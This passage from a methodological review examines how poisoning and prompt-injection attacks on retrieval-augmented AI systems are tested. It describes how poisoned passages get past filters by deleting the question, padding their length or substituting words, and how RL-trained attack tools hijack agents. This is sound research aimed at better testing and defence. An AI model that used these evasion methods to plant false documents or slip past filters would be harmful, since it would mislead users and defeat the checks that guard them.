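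With retrieval almost guaranteed, the remaining differences come from the generator. On HotpotQA, the success rate ranged from about 10% to 80%, depending on the model. These rates exclude queries to which the clean system already gave the attacker's answer. The exclusion brings b close to zero, but the rates therefore don't cover the full query set.

Chang and colleagues did not test reranking, which can remove a poisoned text after the retriever has returned it. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared a simple pipeline of retriever and generator with one that also splits documents into chunks and reranks them. CRCP, the team's own attack, builds a document from passages that each make sense alone and optimises them against a stand-in reranker. These are the success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o:

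| Attack | Retriever and generator only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% | 13% |
| RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

The four attacks look almost equally effective in the simple pipeline, but only the attack designed for the longer pipeline still works there. The team argues this is because chunking separates the parts of a poisoned document that work together, and because rerankers prefer passages that answer the question directly. To measure the first effect, the team divided the question's similarity to the best single chunk by its similarity to the whole document. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP.

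The direction of this result is plausible, but the size of the drop needs confirmation. An original PoisonedRAG text consists of a question and about 30 words, so it should fit whole into a 512-character chunk. Yet the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was only about 0.71 at that size, so Nie and colleagues may have used longer documents. It is also odd that rerankers that favor direct answers would reject a text that repeats the question and then answers it. The paper is also inconsistent about its own attack, because the text gives a loss of 19 points for removing one component, while the table shows 49.

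The comparison is also hard to interpret because the longer pipeline adds chunking and reranking together, and both reported measures, accuracy and ASR, concern only the final answer. A drop from 88% to 13% could mean that the retriever missed the poisoned chunks or that the reranker discarded them. Measuring the share of questions with a poisoned chunk in the top-k before and after reranking would show which happened.

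### How the rest of the corpus changes the result

Genuine documents compete with poisoned ones first for places in the top-k and then for influence on the answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 13 attacks and 7 defences. Seven attacks aim for a chosen false answer, three for a refusal, and three for a refusal whenever a trigger phrase appears. The team ran them on five question sets and on two expanded versions of each, one with a medium number of added texts containing the correct answer and one with a large number. It used 100 target questions for each kind of attack. The clean system did not give the attacker's answer to any of these questions, so b should again be close to zero.

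| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | Original: F1 / ASR | Medium expansion: F1 / ASR | Large expansion: F1 / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.96 / 62% | 0.48 / 11% | 0.19 / 3% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger variant | 0.95 / 88% | 0.40 / 50% | 0.17 / 20% |

The extra texts lowered the F1 scores for retrieval. They must also have lowered s for PoisonedRAG, from at least 0.62 on the original set to at most about 0.23 in the medium expansion. Poisoned texts took 48% of the places in that expansion, so they reached the generator for at least 48% of the questions, and s was at most 0.11 ÷ 0.48. A generator that receives several correct passages alongside a false one gives the false answer much less often.

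CorruptRAG, whose texts also discredit the correct answer, remained more effective. Its s was at least 0.50 in the medium expansion, although its texts took fewer places than PoisonedRAG's. The benchmark shares several authors with the paper that introduced CorruptRAG, so an independent comparison would be useful.

An F1 score of 0.48 came with an ASR of 69% for the false passage in PoisonedRAG's original experiment, but 11% here. The generators differ, so the corpus can't account for the whole gap, but the same share of poisoned texts among those retrieved clearly doesn't imply the same attack success. The other retrieved texts matter a great deal. In the original Natural Questions corpus, the retriever found only one text with the correct answer for most target questions.

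The benchmark was also an attempt to replicate PoisonedRAG. On the original Natural Questions set, its retrieval F1 was 0.96, the same as Zou and colleagues had reported, but its ASR was 62% instead of 97%. Retrieval exposure was therefore the same on average, and the gap in ASR arose after retrieval. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute it to the change of generator, which they made because PaLM 2 was no longer available. They also chose their own target questions and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers, and either choice could have contributed.

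Measuring each stage also helps explain why an attack fails completely. Phantom, a trigger-based attack, had an ASR of 0% on Natural Questions, far below the rate in its original paper. Its F1 was also 0.00, so none of its texts reached the generator. The result therefore doesn't show whether those texts would have worked on GPT-4o-mini.

Defences act at different stages too. On Natural Questions, a filter that removes texts with unusual wording lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG only from 62% to 60%. InstructRAG, which has the model reason about the retrieved documents before it answers, lowered it only to 57%, though it cut the success rate of one refusal attack from 87% to 0%. TrustRAG filters documents and also changes how the system resolves conflicts between them. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%.

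### Varying one setting or several

Both Zhang, Xin and colleagues and Zou and colleagues mostly varied the retriever, the generator or k one at a time, leaving everything else at its default. Pereira and colleagues used a factorial design, testing every combination of their chosen settings, and measured both stages. Their measure Poison@k records whether a poisoned document is in the top-k, and its average over the questions is r. The table compares the average effects on r and on the ASR, in percentage points, from their regression. For effects that were not among the five largest for their measure, the table gives the maximum possible size.

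| Change | Effect on r | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 to a graph-based retriever | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| BM25 to an embedding retriever | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| HotpotQA to MS-MARCO questions | −10.3 | at most 4.4 either way |
| k from 2 to 5 | +9.2 | at most 4.4 either way |
| Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b as generator | none possible | +16.9 |
| Poisoned texts in a second database as well | at most 4.0 either way | +6.2 |

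Raising k changed the ASR much less than it changed r, presumably because it also brought in more clean passages. The embedding retriever lowered the ASR by more than it lowered r, seemingly because it found better genuine passages as well as fewer poisoned ones. The choice of generator had the largest effect on the ASR, which measuring retrieval alone could not have shown.

These averages can hide interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. The strongest interaction was between question set and retriever, with an average coefficient of 0.155, followed by the three-way interaction between question set, retriever and k, at 0.134. The graph-based retriever kept out many more poisoned documents on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, where r stayed high for all three retrievers and approached its maximum as k grew. The graph-based retriever's average effect of −17 points therefore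 doesn't describe either question set well.

Some interaction follows from the formula alone. Suppose Halden's system has r = 0.8, s = 0.5 and b = 0, so the ASR is r × s, or 40%. A reranker that halves r would reduce the ASR to 20%, as would a new generator that halves s. Adding the two 20-point reductions would suggest an ASR of 0%, but both changes together give 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, because each change halves the ASR rather than subtracting a fixed 20 points.

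This suggests that varying one setting at a time is enough when a setting affects only r or only s, because testers can then measure the stages separately and multiply the results. It is also right for a narrow question about a fixed system, such as what happens if Halden changes only k. With the settings that Pereira and colleagues chose, this approach would have required testing 11 configurations instead of 432.

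Testers need a factorial design when a setting can affect both stages, as k does, or when they want to recommend a combination they wouldn't otherwise have run. They also need one to support a general claim such as "graph-based retrieval is safer", which may hold on one question set and fail on another. They can keep the number of configurations down by including only the settings they suspect of interacting. Halden might cross two values of k with two generators and with the forum in or out of the index, which makes eight configurations.

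Even a full factorial design covers only the values that testers choose. Pereira and colleagues found no consistent difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, while Nie and colleagues found large differences between chunks of 128 and 512 characters. These results are compatible, since 512 tokens of English are roughly 2,000 characters and a short poisoned text fits easily into a chunk of either 512 or 768 tokens. The 432 configurations also all use one kind of attack, no reranker, and the same 100 pairs of questions, selected to be similar across the two sets. Testing more configurations improves the evidence about the settings, but not about whether the results hold for other questions.

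### The case for the end-to-end rate

A test report should give the end-to-end ASR first, ahead of the separate retrieval and generation figures that engineers use. A customer who reads "seven days" is misled whichever component failed, and a poisoned post that the generator ignores does that customer no harm. In PoisonedRAG, repeated questions filled every retrieved place but succeeded 3% of the time, so a team that reported only retrieval would have raised a false alarm.

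Testing the stages in isolation can also give wrong answers. Chang and colleagues tested email agents, which search a mailbox and then act on what they find, in two ways. They either placed the malicious instructions directly in the agent's context or ran the complete attack, in which the retriever had to find the email. With GPT-4o-mini, the instructions to run a harmful program succeeded 4% of the time when placed directly and 26% in the complete attack. For a message that was meant to copy itself into outgoing emails, the order was reversed, with 83% when placed directly and 46% in the complete attack. The retriever returned the malicious email every time in both complete attacks, so the difference lay in what the agent did with it. The prefix that gets a text retrieved is also part of what the model reads, and it can make the instructions more or less effective. (Each figure covers only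 ten questions, repeated five times.)

Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring r and s in the same complete runs that produce the ASR. This requires little more than saving the list of chunks that reached the generator for each question. The ASR alone may then be enough to decide whether to launch a system, but it can't explain why the ASR changed after an update. For example, Halden's ASR might fall from 35% to 10% after an update that replaced the generator and rebuilt the index. If s fell, the new model is probably harder to mislead. If r fell because the rebuilt index left out the forum by mistake, the old risk will return when somebody fixes the index.

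## Test sets that make poisoned documents too easy to detect

Halden could protect its generator with a filter, a program that inspects each retrieved document and blocks suspicious ones. To test the filter, the team writes 50 poisoned posts and opens each one with the customer's question, as PoisonedRAG does. The filter blocks all 50. It may have detected the false claims, or only the word-for-word repetition of a question, which is rare in ordinary posts. If it detected only the repetition, a fraudster who leaves out the question will get past it.

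Kumar and Sahaym (2026) use the term "construction cue" for a giveaway that poisoned documents share because of how testers built them. In their preprint, *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, they investigated how far such cues explain the good results of published filters.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many filters give each document a suspicion score and block those at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that the filter lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it blocks. The operating point is the threshold the filter runs at, together with the two error rates at that threshold.

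AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It measures the ranking, so it needs no threshold. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose Halden's filter blocks posts that score 0.5 or more, and the team tests it on two sets of poisoned posts, each combined with the same five harmless posts.

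| | Scores of poisoned posts | Scores of harmless posts | AUROC | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that repeat the question | 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Posts that don't | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.95 | 100% | 0% |

Four poisoned and five harmless posts make 20 poisoned-harmless pairs. Without the repeated question, the poisoned post still scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/20. But all four poisoned posts now score below the 0.5 threshold, so the filter blocks none of them. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it barely changes when all the poisoned posts fall below the threshold together.

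Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.25 would catch three of the four posts and still block nothing harmless. Lowering it to 0.12 would catch all four but also block one harmless post in five. But Halden would have no reason to lower the threshold if it had run only the easier test, where any value between 0.20 and 0.90 gives perfect results.

False positives matter because nearly all retrieved documents are harmless. If Halden answers 1,000 questions a day from five chunks each, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate removes about 250 harmless chunks a day, some of which contain the answer the customer needed. A miss rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a filter that blocks every chunk has a miss rate of zero.

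### Checking the test set before running a filter

Kumar and Sahaym propose two checks that need only the poisoned documents, their target questions and the clean corpus. Verbatim containment is the share of poisoned documents that contain their target question word for word, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. Length overlap is the share of poisoned documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for the clean corpus.

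Suppose 18 of 20 poisoned posts contain the customer's question, so containment is 0.90. Suppose also that harmless forum posts run from 40 words at the 5th percentile to 300 at the 95th, and 6 of the poisoned posts fall in that range, so length overlap is 0.30. A filter could do well on this test by searching for the question or by counting words.

PoisonedRAG's containment depends on whether a team runs the published code or copies passages from the released file. The code puts the target question and a full stop before each passage when inserting it into the corpus, but the file stores only the passage. Containment is therefore 1.00 with the code and 0.00 with the file, though either team can truthfully write that it tested its filter on PoisonedRAG.

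Length can reveal poisoned documents just as easily. Kumar and Sahaym used PoisonedRAG's template to generate poisoned texts for a corpus of medical abstracts. The texts had a median of 42 words and zero length overlap with the abstracts, so a detector that only counted words separated the two without error. Low overlap can also result from how the corpus was prepared. In a corpus of legal contracts, the team had cut every clean chunk to exactly 150 words, so almost any other length stood out.

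### Deleting the question

In the clearest experiment, Kumar and Sahaym tested filters on PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions, first with the question in front of each passage and then without it, keeping everything else unchanged. One filter was RAGuard, which flags a passage if its similarity to the question is unusual or if its two halves differ unusually in predictability. Kumar and Sahaym found no public code for RAGuard, so they wrote their own version. For comparison, they also ran a simple detector that does little more than look for the question in the passage.

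| | With the question | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages retrieved | 99% | 93% |
| RAGuard: AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| RAGuard: miss rate | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| RAGuard: false-positive rate | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Question detector: miss rate | 0% | 88.2% |
| Question detector: false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.3% |

With the question included, the simple detector produced fewer false positives than RAGuard and missed fewer poisoned passages. Without the question, RAGuard missed about three-quarters of the poisoned passages. It also ranked passages much less accurately, so a new threshold would not have helped much. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would have missed 79.6% of the poisoned passages.

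A test should include poisoned passages that don't repeat the question, because an attacker who expects a filter might well leave it out, even if that makes the attack less effective. One could argue that the repeated question is part of the attack, since it helps a passage reach the top-k, and that a filter which catches it is working as intended. The strength of this argument depends on how much an attacker loses by leaving the question out. Judging by the 93% figure, the attacker loses very little, but that figure comes from a corpus of 24,295 documents with ten retrieved for each question. In Zou and colleagues' much larger corpus, leaving out the question halved the poisoned share of the top five, but the attack still succeeded on 69% of questions.

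### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Kumar and Sahaym also trained their own filter, a small neural network whose inputs include a document's length and its overlap with the question. It made no errors on the short medical texts. They then shuffled the words in sentences from the clean corpus and used these sentences to pad the poisoned texts to normal length without adding meaning.

The AUROC fell only to 0.953, but the filter now missed 98.6% of the poisoned texts at its operating threshold. The share of planted texts that reached the generator's context rose from 0% to 94%. A threshold that blocked 5% of harmless documents would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. Reporting only the AUROC would have made the filter look effective even though it stopped almost none of the poisoned texts.

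The filter had learned that short documents are poisoned, so it treated longer ones as safe. When the team retrained it without length as an input, the miss rate on padded texts was 2.6%. A different type of model, given all the original inputs, missed none. The experiment shows that a threshold can fail while the ranking remains accurate, but not how often this happens with other filters. Padding also raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage from 0% to 82.7%. That stage removes groups of similar passages and has no threshold learned from examples.

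Correcting the threshold is harder in practice than you would expect from the 32.1%. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the texts with ordinary medical sentences and reset the threshold using scores from clean documents, the miss rate fell only from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the false-positive rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

Padding can distort a test. RAGuard missed 51.9% of the texts padded with ordinary sentences but none of those padded with shuffled words. It relies partly on how predictable a text is, and shuffled words are highly unpredictable, so this padding removed one cue but added another. An earlier draft of the preprint highlighted a similar failure in another filter that measures predictability, but the team withdrew that claim after the shuffled padding reversed the result.

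Removing only one cue can also mislead testers. Deleting the question raised the miss rate of the team's own filter by 0.9 percentage points on the medical corpus and by 42.1 on a financial one. Matching the length raised it by 98.3 points on the medical corpus and by 1.4 on the financial one. Testers who deleted only the question from the medical texts would have concluded that the filter didn't depend on any cue.

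### How far the evidence goes

Kumar and Sahaym claim more broadly that the two checks predict which test sets will produce near-perfect results. Four corpora are too few to establish this, and the team wrote the poisoned texts for three of them. The checks also fail to predict how individual filters behave. The predicted direction of change was wrong in 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence, compared with about 45 expected from guessing. Testers can use the checks to detect a cue, but not to determine whether a particular filter relies on it.

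The main experiments are also small, with 40 questions per evaluation, and they all used the same retriever without a reranker. The team wrote its own versions of most of the filters, which can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, one filter blocked most of the clean corpus because of a mistake that the team later corrected. A conference had rejected a still earlier version, and the team withdrew all of that version's numbers after checking the code.

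The effect was much smaller when the team ran the released code of two defences, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, on PoisonedRAG's passages. They tested each defence on 100 questions with a different retriever. For each question, they gave the defence either ten passages (the five poisoned ones and five clean ones) or only the five of those ten that the retriever ranked highest.

| Poisoned passages removed | With the question | Question deleted |
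|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, ten passages | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| RAGDefender, ten passages | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% | 59.6% |

Both defences look for passages that resemble one another, and PoisonedRAG's five passages per question remain similar even without the question. The larger drops in the top five are partly due to retrieval. Without the question, the top five contained an average of 2.40 poisoned passages instead of 4.79, so there were fewer similar passages to find. RAGDefender removed a smaller share of them, but the attacker was still worse off because fewer poisoned passages remained, 0.97 per question instead of 1.37.

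A high removal rate can also hide cases where the generator receives no documents. When the question was placed in front of the poisoned text, all of the top five passages were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG passed no documents to the generator for 84. That prevents the false answer, but a customer may instead get a refusal or an answer from the model's training, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to make the help desk useless.

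### What published evaluations report

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and checked the papers, code and data for construction cues.

| Poisoned documents used | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contained the target question | 8 |
| Had another cue, such as unusual length or repeated text | 5 |
| Did not contain the question and had neither of these cues | 2 |
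| Could not be determined | 6 |

Some of the other cues were at least as strong as the repeated question. In one evaluation, the poisoned texts had 119 to 162 words and every clean text had 100, so counting words detected the poisoned texts with an AUROC of 0.999. The survey could not classify six evaluations, including RAGuard's own, so it doesn't show that RAGuard's published results depended on the repeated question. The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues is one of the eight whose poisoned texts contained the question. This doesn't invalidate its results, but they apply to attackers who repeat the question.

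The survey counts twelve evaluations that gave no false-positive rate at the operating point. Its table marks only ten with a plain "no", so the total must include two of three borderline cases, one of which is a defence that doesn't classify documents. Still, readers of about half of the surveyed papers can't tell how many harmless documents the defence blocks. The survey also lists three evaluations that tested poisoned texts without the question, but none reported false positives for that test.

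A filter that catches nearly all poisoned texts can also block many harmless ones. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, their version of TrustRAG's first stage missed only 0.9% of the poisoned texts in the financial corpus, but it also blocked 66.5% of the harmless candidates. Comparing filters at the same false-positive rate avoids favoring one just because it blocks more.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *GuardRAG* that it is practical to report both how many poisoned texts a filter misses and how many clean ones it removes. On PoisonedRAG's released passages, their filter removed all the retrieved poisoned texts for Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 95% for MS-MARCO. It also removed 6%, 3% and 10% of the clean texts, respectively. Halden could use these figures to decide whether the protection is worth the lost documents.

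GuardRAG's results still depend on the attack. The filter finds compact groups of at least three similar documents and removes the most suspicious one. This approach is well suited to attacks that plant five texts per question. In 896 of 900 cases that Jiao and colleagues examined, the poisoned texts were closer to one another than to the clean ones. A single poisoned text, as in CorruptRAG, would be removed only if it fell into a group with at least two other documents. Containment and length overlap don't measure how similar the poisoned texts are to one another, so a test set can pass both checks and still make detection easy.

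### Counting rewordings as separate attacks

The 500 passages in PoisonedRAG's released set for Natural Questions all use the same method. A filter that recognises the method may catch all of them, in which case the size of the set gives a false impression of breadth. Automated red-teaming makes this problem worse because it can produce thousands of variations on one idea.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in AI agents that read emails, documents and web pages and then act on them. They compared RL-Hammer and *PISmith* (2026), two tools that learn to write indirect prompt injections through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each attack that works. On 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

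The team then trained both the model and Llama-3.1-8B to resist the attacks in each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies correct responses. They tested the retrained models on 40 new tasks with three attack methods not used in training. The table shows the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three methods worked. Its last column is for a third collection, from the team's own tool.

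| Tasks hijacked, out of 40 | Trained on RL-Hammer's texts | Trained on PISmith's texts | Trained on PIPETTE's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collections produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only one of these differences is large, and the others amount to one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard for the defence. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results show that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but they are weak evidence that PISmith's texts are generally worse for training.

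He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. The tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could meet the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure how varied the attack strategies were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful text redirects the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a smaller set of basic strategies. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks from a different source. RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith stopped improving early. PIPETTE, which gives its attacker extra reward for successful attacks that known strategies don't explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77,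 respectively.

These scores fit the explanation but don't prove it. Help Net Security notes that the team has not compared the model's ratings with human judgement, and the team doesn't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. PIPETTE also collected more successful texts than either of the other tools, which could partly explain its better results.

The same reasoning applies to testing a filter. Suppose Halden's team has 200 successful posts, of which 190 claim that the returns policy has changed and 10 pretend to come from staff. A filter that blocks the first kind and misses the second catches 95% of the posts but only one of the two strategies. Reporting results by strategy would show that the filter misses the second. The team would need to define the strategies before seeing which posts the filter blocks, so that it couldn't draw the boundaries to suit the result.

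Attack tools may also find more varied attacks if their target keeps changing. *PISmith* describes GPT-Red, an attack model that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models. As the defenders learned to resist old attacks, the attacker had to find new ones. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, using GPT-Red in training led to several times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection. That result doesn't cover instructions hidden in retrieved documents.

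### Attackers who know about the defence

A varied test set may still contain only attacks written before the defence existed, so a defence also needs testing against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter this way. They changed only the target fact in genuine passages, so the poisoned passages didn't repeat the question and had ordinary style and length. The filter's miss rate on Natural Questions was 94.8% for these passages, compared with 11.8% for PoisonedRAG's passages without the question.

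They then let an attacker replace individual words and see after each attempt whether the document had passed the filter. With up to 500 attempts per document, the miss rate reached 97.7%. The retriever still returned 87% of the documents, so about 85% were both retrieved and missed by the filter (0.87 × 0.977 ≈ 0.85). Most of the damage came from knowing which cues to avoid, and the repeated attempts added little.

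The same documents also got past RAGuard 89.7% of the time, although the attacker had not adapted them to it. The comparison figure for unadapted passages is 16.2%, but it is hard to interpret. Kumar and Sahaym describe those passages as lacking the question, yet RAGuard missed 76.3% of such passages in their main experiment. The 16.2% is much closer to RAGuard's result for passages with the question. If the unadapted passages did contain the question, deleting it could explain most of the increase from 16.2% to 89.7%.

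He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but the two search methods they used to test their retrained agents had no instructions about PIPETTE itself. These methods could make about 250 attempts per task and revised their attacks based on the agent's responses. They succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and method. An attacker who also knew what the agents had learned to check for might do better, so these rates are best read as a minimum for the attacker they assume.

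## What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) are unsound, either because the rates being compared measure different things or because the judge made mistakes. They discuss jailbreaks, but their argument also applies, with some changes, to RAG systems.

### The quantity behind the rate

Halden's managers want to use the 35% from their test to estimate the attack success rate for customers and attackers outside it. The quantity they want to estimate is called the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as the probability that an attack succeeds on a randomly drawn goal, and testers have to specify three things to define that probability. The last column of this table applies their scheme to a poisoning test.

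| | Jailbreak | Poisoning test of a RAG system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal distribution | Harmful requests, and how likely each one is | Target questions with their false answers, and how often customers ask each question |
| Conditions | The attacker's knowledge and resources, the model's settings, the number of attempts | The same, plus the corpus, the retriever, the number of chunks retrieved and the number of inserted documents |
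| Success criterion | What counts as harmful compliance | What counts as giving the false answer |

In a poisoning test of a help desk, the attacker controls some of the documents but an unsuspecting customer types the question, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker types the request. The goal distribution is easier to define for the help desk because evaluators can use its logs of customers' questions. Researchers who study jailbreaks often have to make up their lists of harmful requests.

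A sound comparison of two attack success rates (ASRs) requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate, are worth comparing. For example, comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one would be unfair even in a larger trial. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand.

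Attack success rates (ASRs) in RAG research can measure different things. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), for example, counts successes only among questions for which the retriever returned the planted document. The resulting ASR measures only the generation stage, so it isn't comparable to one calculated over all the target questions.

Comparing different kinds of goals causes a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a list of requests about adult content may be a much easier test than a list about hate speech. A higher ASR on one list is then weak evidence that the model is more prone to that kind of harm. Halden might measure 60% for questions about returns and 20% for questions about firmware only because the false answer "seven days" was plausible and the false firmware versions were absurd.

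The goals also have to be valid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models had complied with these 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules if the model had complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. In a poisoning test, the equivalent mistake is using a "false" answer that is true or that would mislead nobody. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the false answers for PoisonedRAG and checked by hand that each differed from the correct one. This guards against answers that are true, but not against answers that would mislead nobody.

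### One attempt or any success

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example compares two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, which optimises text added to the request. For GCG, they generated one response per request. For their own method, they generated 392 per request, eight under each of 49 model settings, and a second model picked the most promising one for judging. This comes close to counting a request as a success if any of the 392 responses succeeded.

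The calculation for Halden's ten drafts applies here too. For K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The success rates of 89% and 31% therefore don't establish which jailbreak is more effective. GCG builds its final prompt in 500 steps, so a fairer comparison would have tried the prompts from 392 of those steps and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

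Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone. They sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat unmodified, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the model's responses highly random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports an any-success rate for a new attack should show that the attack beats plain repetition. In a poisoning test, the baseline would be planting a simple false passage and asking the question just as many times.

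The formula for the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts works for a single question but not for an average over many. Suppose the ASR for one attempt is 35%. If every question has a 35% chance, ten attempts will succeed at least once on 99% of the questions. If half the questions have a 70% chance and the other half have none, ten attempts will succeed on only 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they made the responses of Llama 2 13B Chat more random. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

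The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a similar result in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of indirect prompt injection on an agent that handled simulated emails, files and bank accounts. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates don't describe current models. Across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

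If every case had had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The remaining 20% must therefore be cases where the attack rarely or never worked. In another of CAISI's experiments, improving the attack made a larger difference. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new one that British and American testers wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. They developed it on some of the agent's tasks and measured it on others, so the 81% doesn't simply reflect tuning to the test.

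In a RAG system, attackers or customers can repeat at least three things:

- Documents: an attacker can plant several at once, or plant another after the first one fails. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested PoisonedRAG's passages on Llama-3-8B. On HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in the output for 60 of 100 questions with one passage per question and for 96 with five. On Natural Questions, it rose from 64 to 92. Treating the passages as independent attempts would predict 99% in both cases. Passages planted together share one context, so they are not separate attempts.
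- Phrasings: customers ask the same thing in different words, and each wording can bring up different chunks.
- Answers: the generator can respond differently to an identical prompt. Zou and colleagues kept this variation small with a setting that makes the output nearly deterministic.

Repeating a test doesn't by itself change what the success rate measures. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported the average, which still estimates the success rate of a single attempt. If they had counted a question as a success whenever any of the ten runs succeeded, the same data would have given an equal or higher rate.

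The more useful count depends on who repeats the attempt and how much harm one success does. Someone attempting a jailbreak usually needs only one harmful response, so the any-success rate is appropriate. At Halden, the harm grows with each customer who reads "seven days", and the one-attempt rate estimates the share of customers who will be misled. But if the help desk could also issue refunds or send files, one success might cause most of the harm, and the any-success rate would matter more.

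Trying several versions of an attack creates further choices. Suppose Halden tests three forum posts on 20 questions. The first succeeds on questions 1 to 7, the second on 5 to 10 and the third on 11 to 13.

| How Halden counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 16 ÷ 60 | 27% |
| Best single post | 7 ÷ 20 | 35% |
| Any post, for each question | 13 ÷ 20 | 65% |

All three figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 35% is biased slightly upward if Halden chose the best post using the same 20 questions, since part of that post's lead may be luck. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the term "Top-1" for both the second and the third count, and that papers often don't explain the calculation.

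### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

The success criterion defines what should count as a success. The judge, whether a person, a rule or a language model, decides what does count, and it makes mistakes. Two rates describe these mistakes. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes, and it has nothing to do with the false-positive rate of a filter. If a is the true rate of success for one attempt, the expected ASR is

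E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. Attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different mistakes on each system, and the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These are the error rates that would produce those figures:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
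|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

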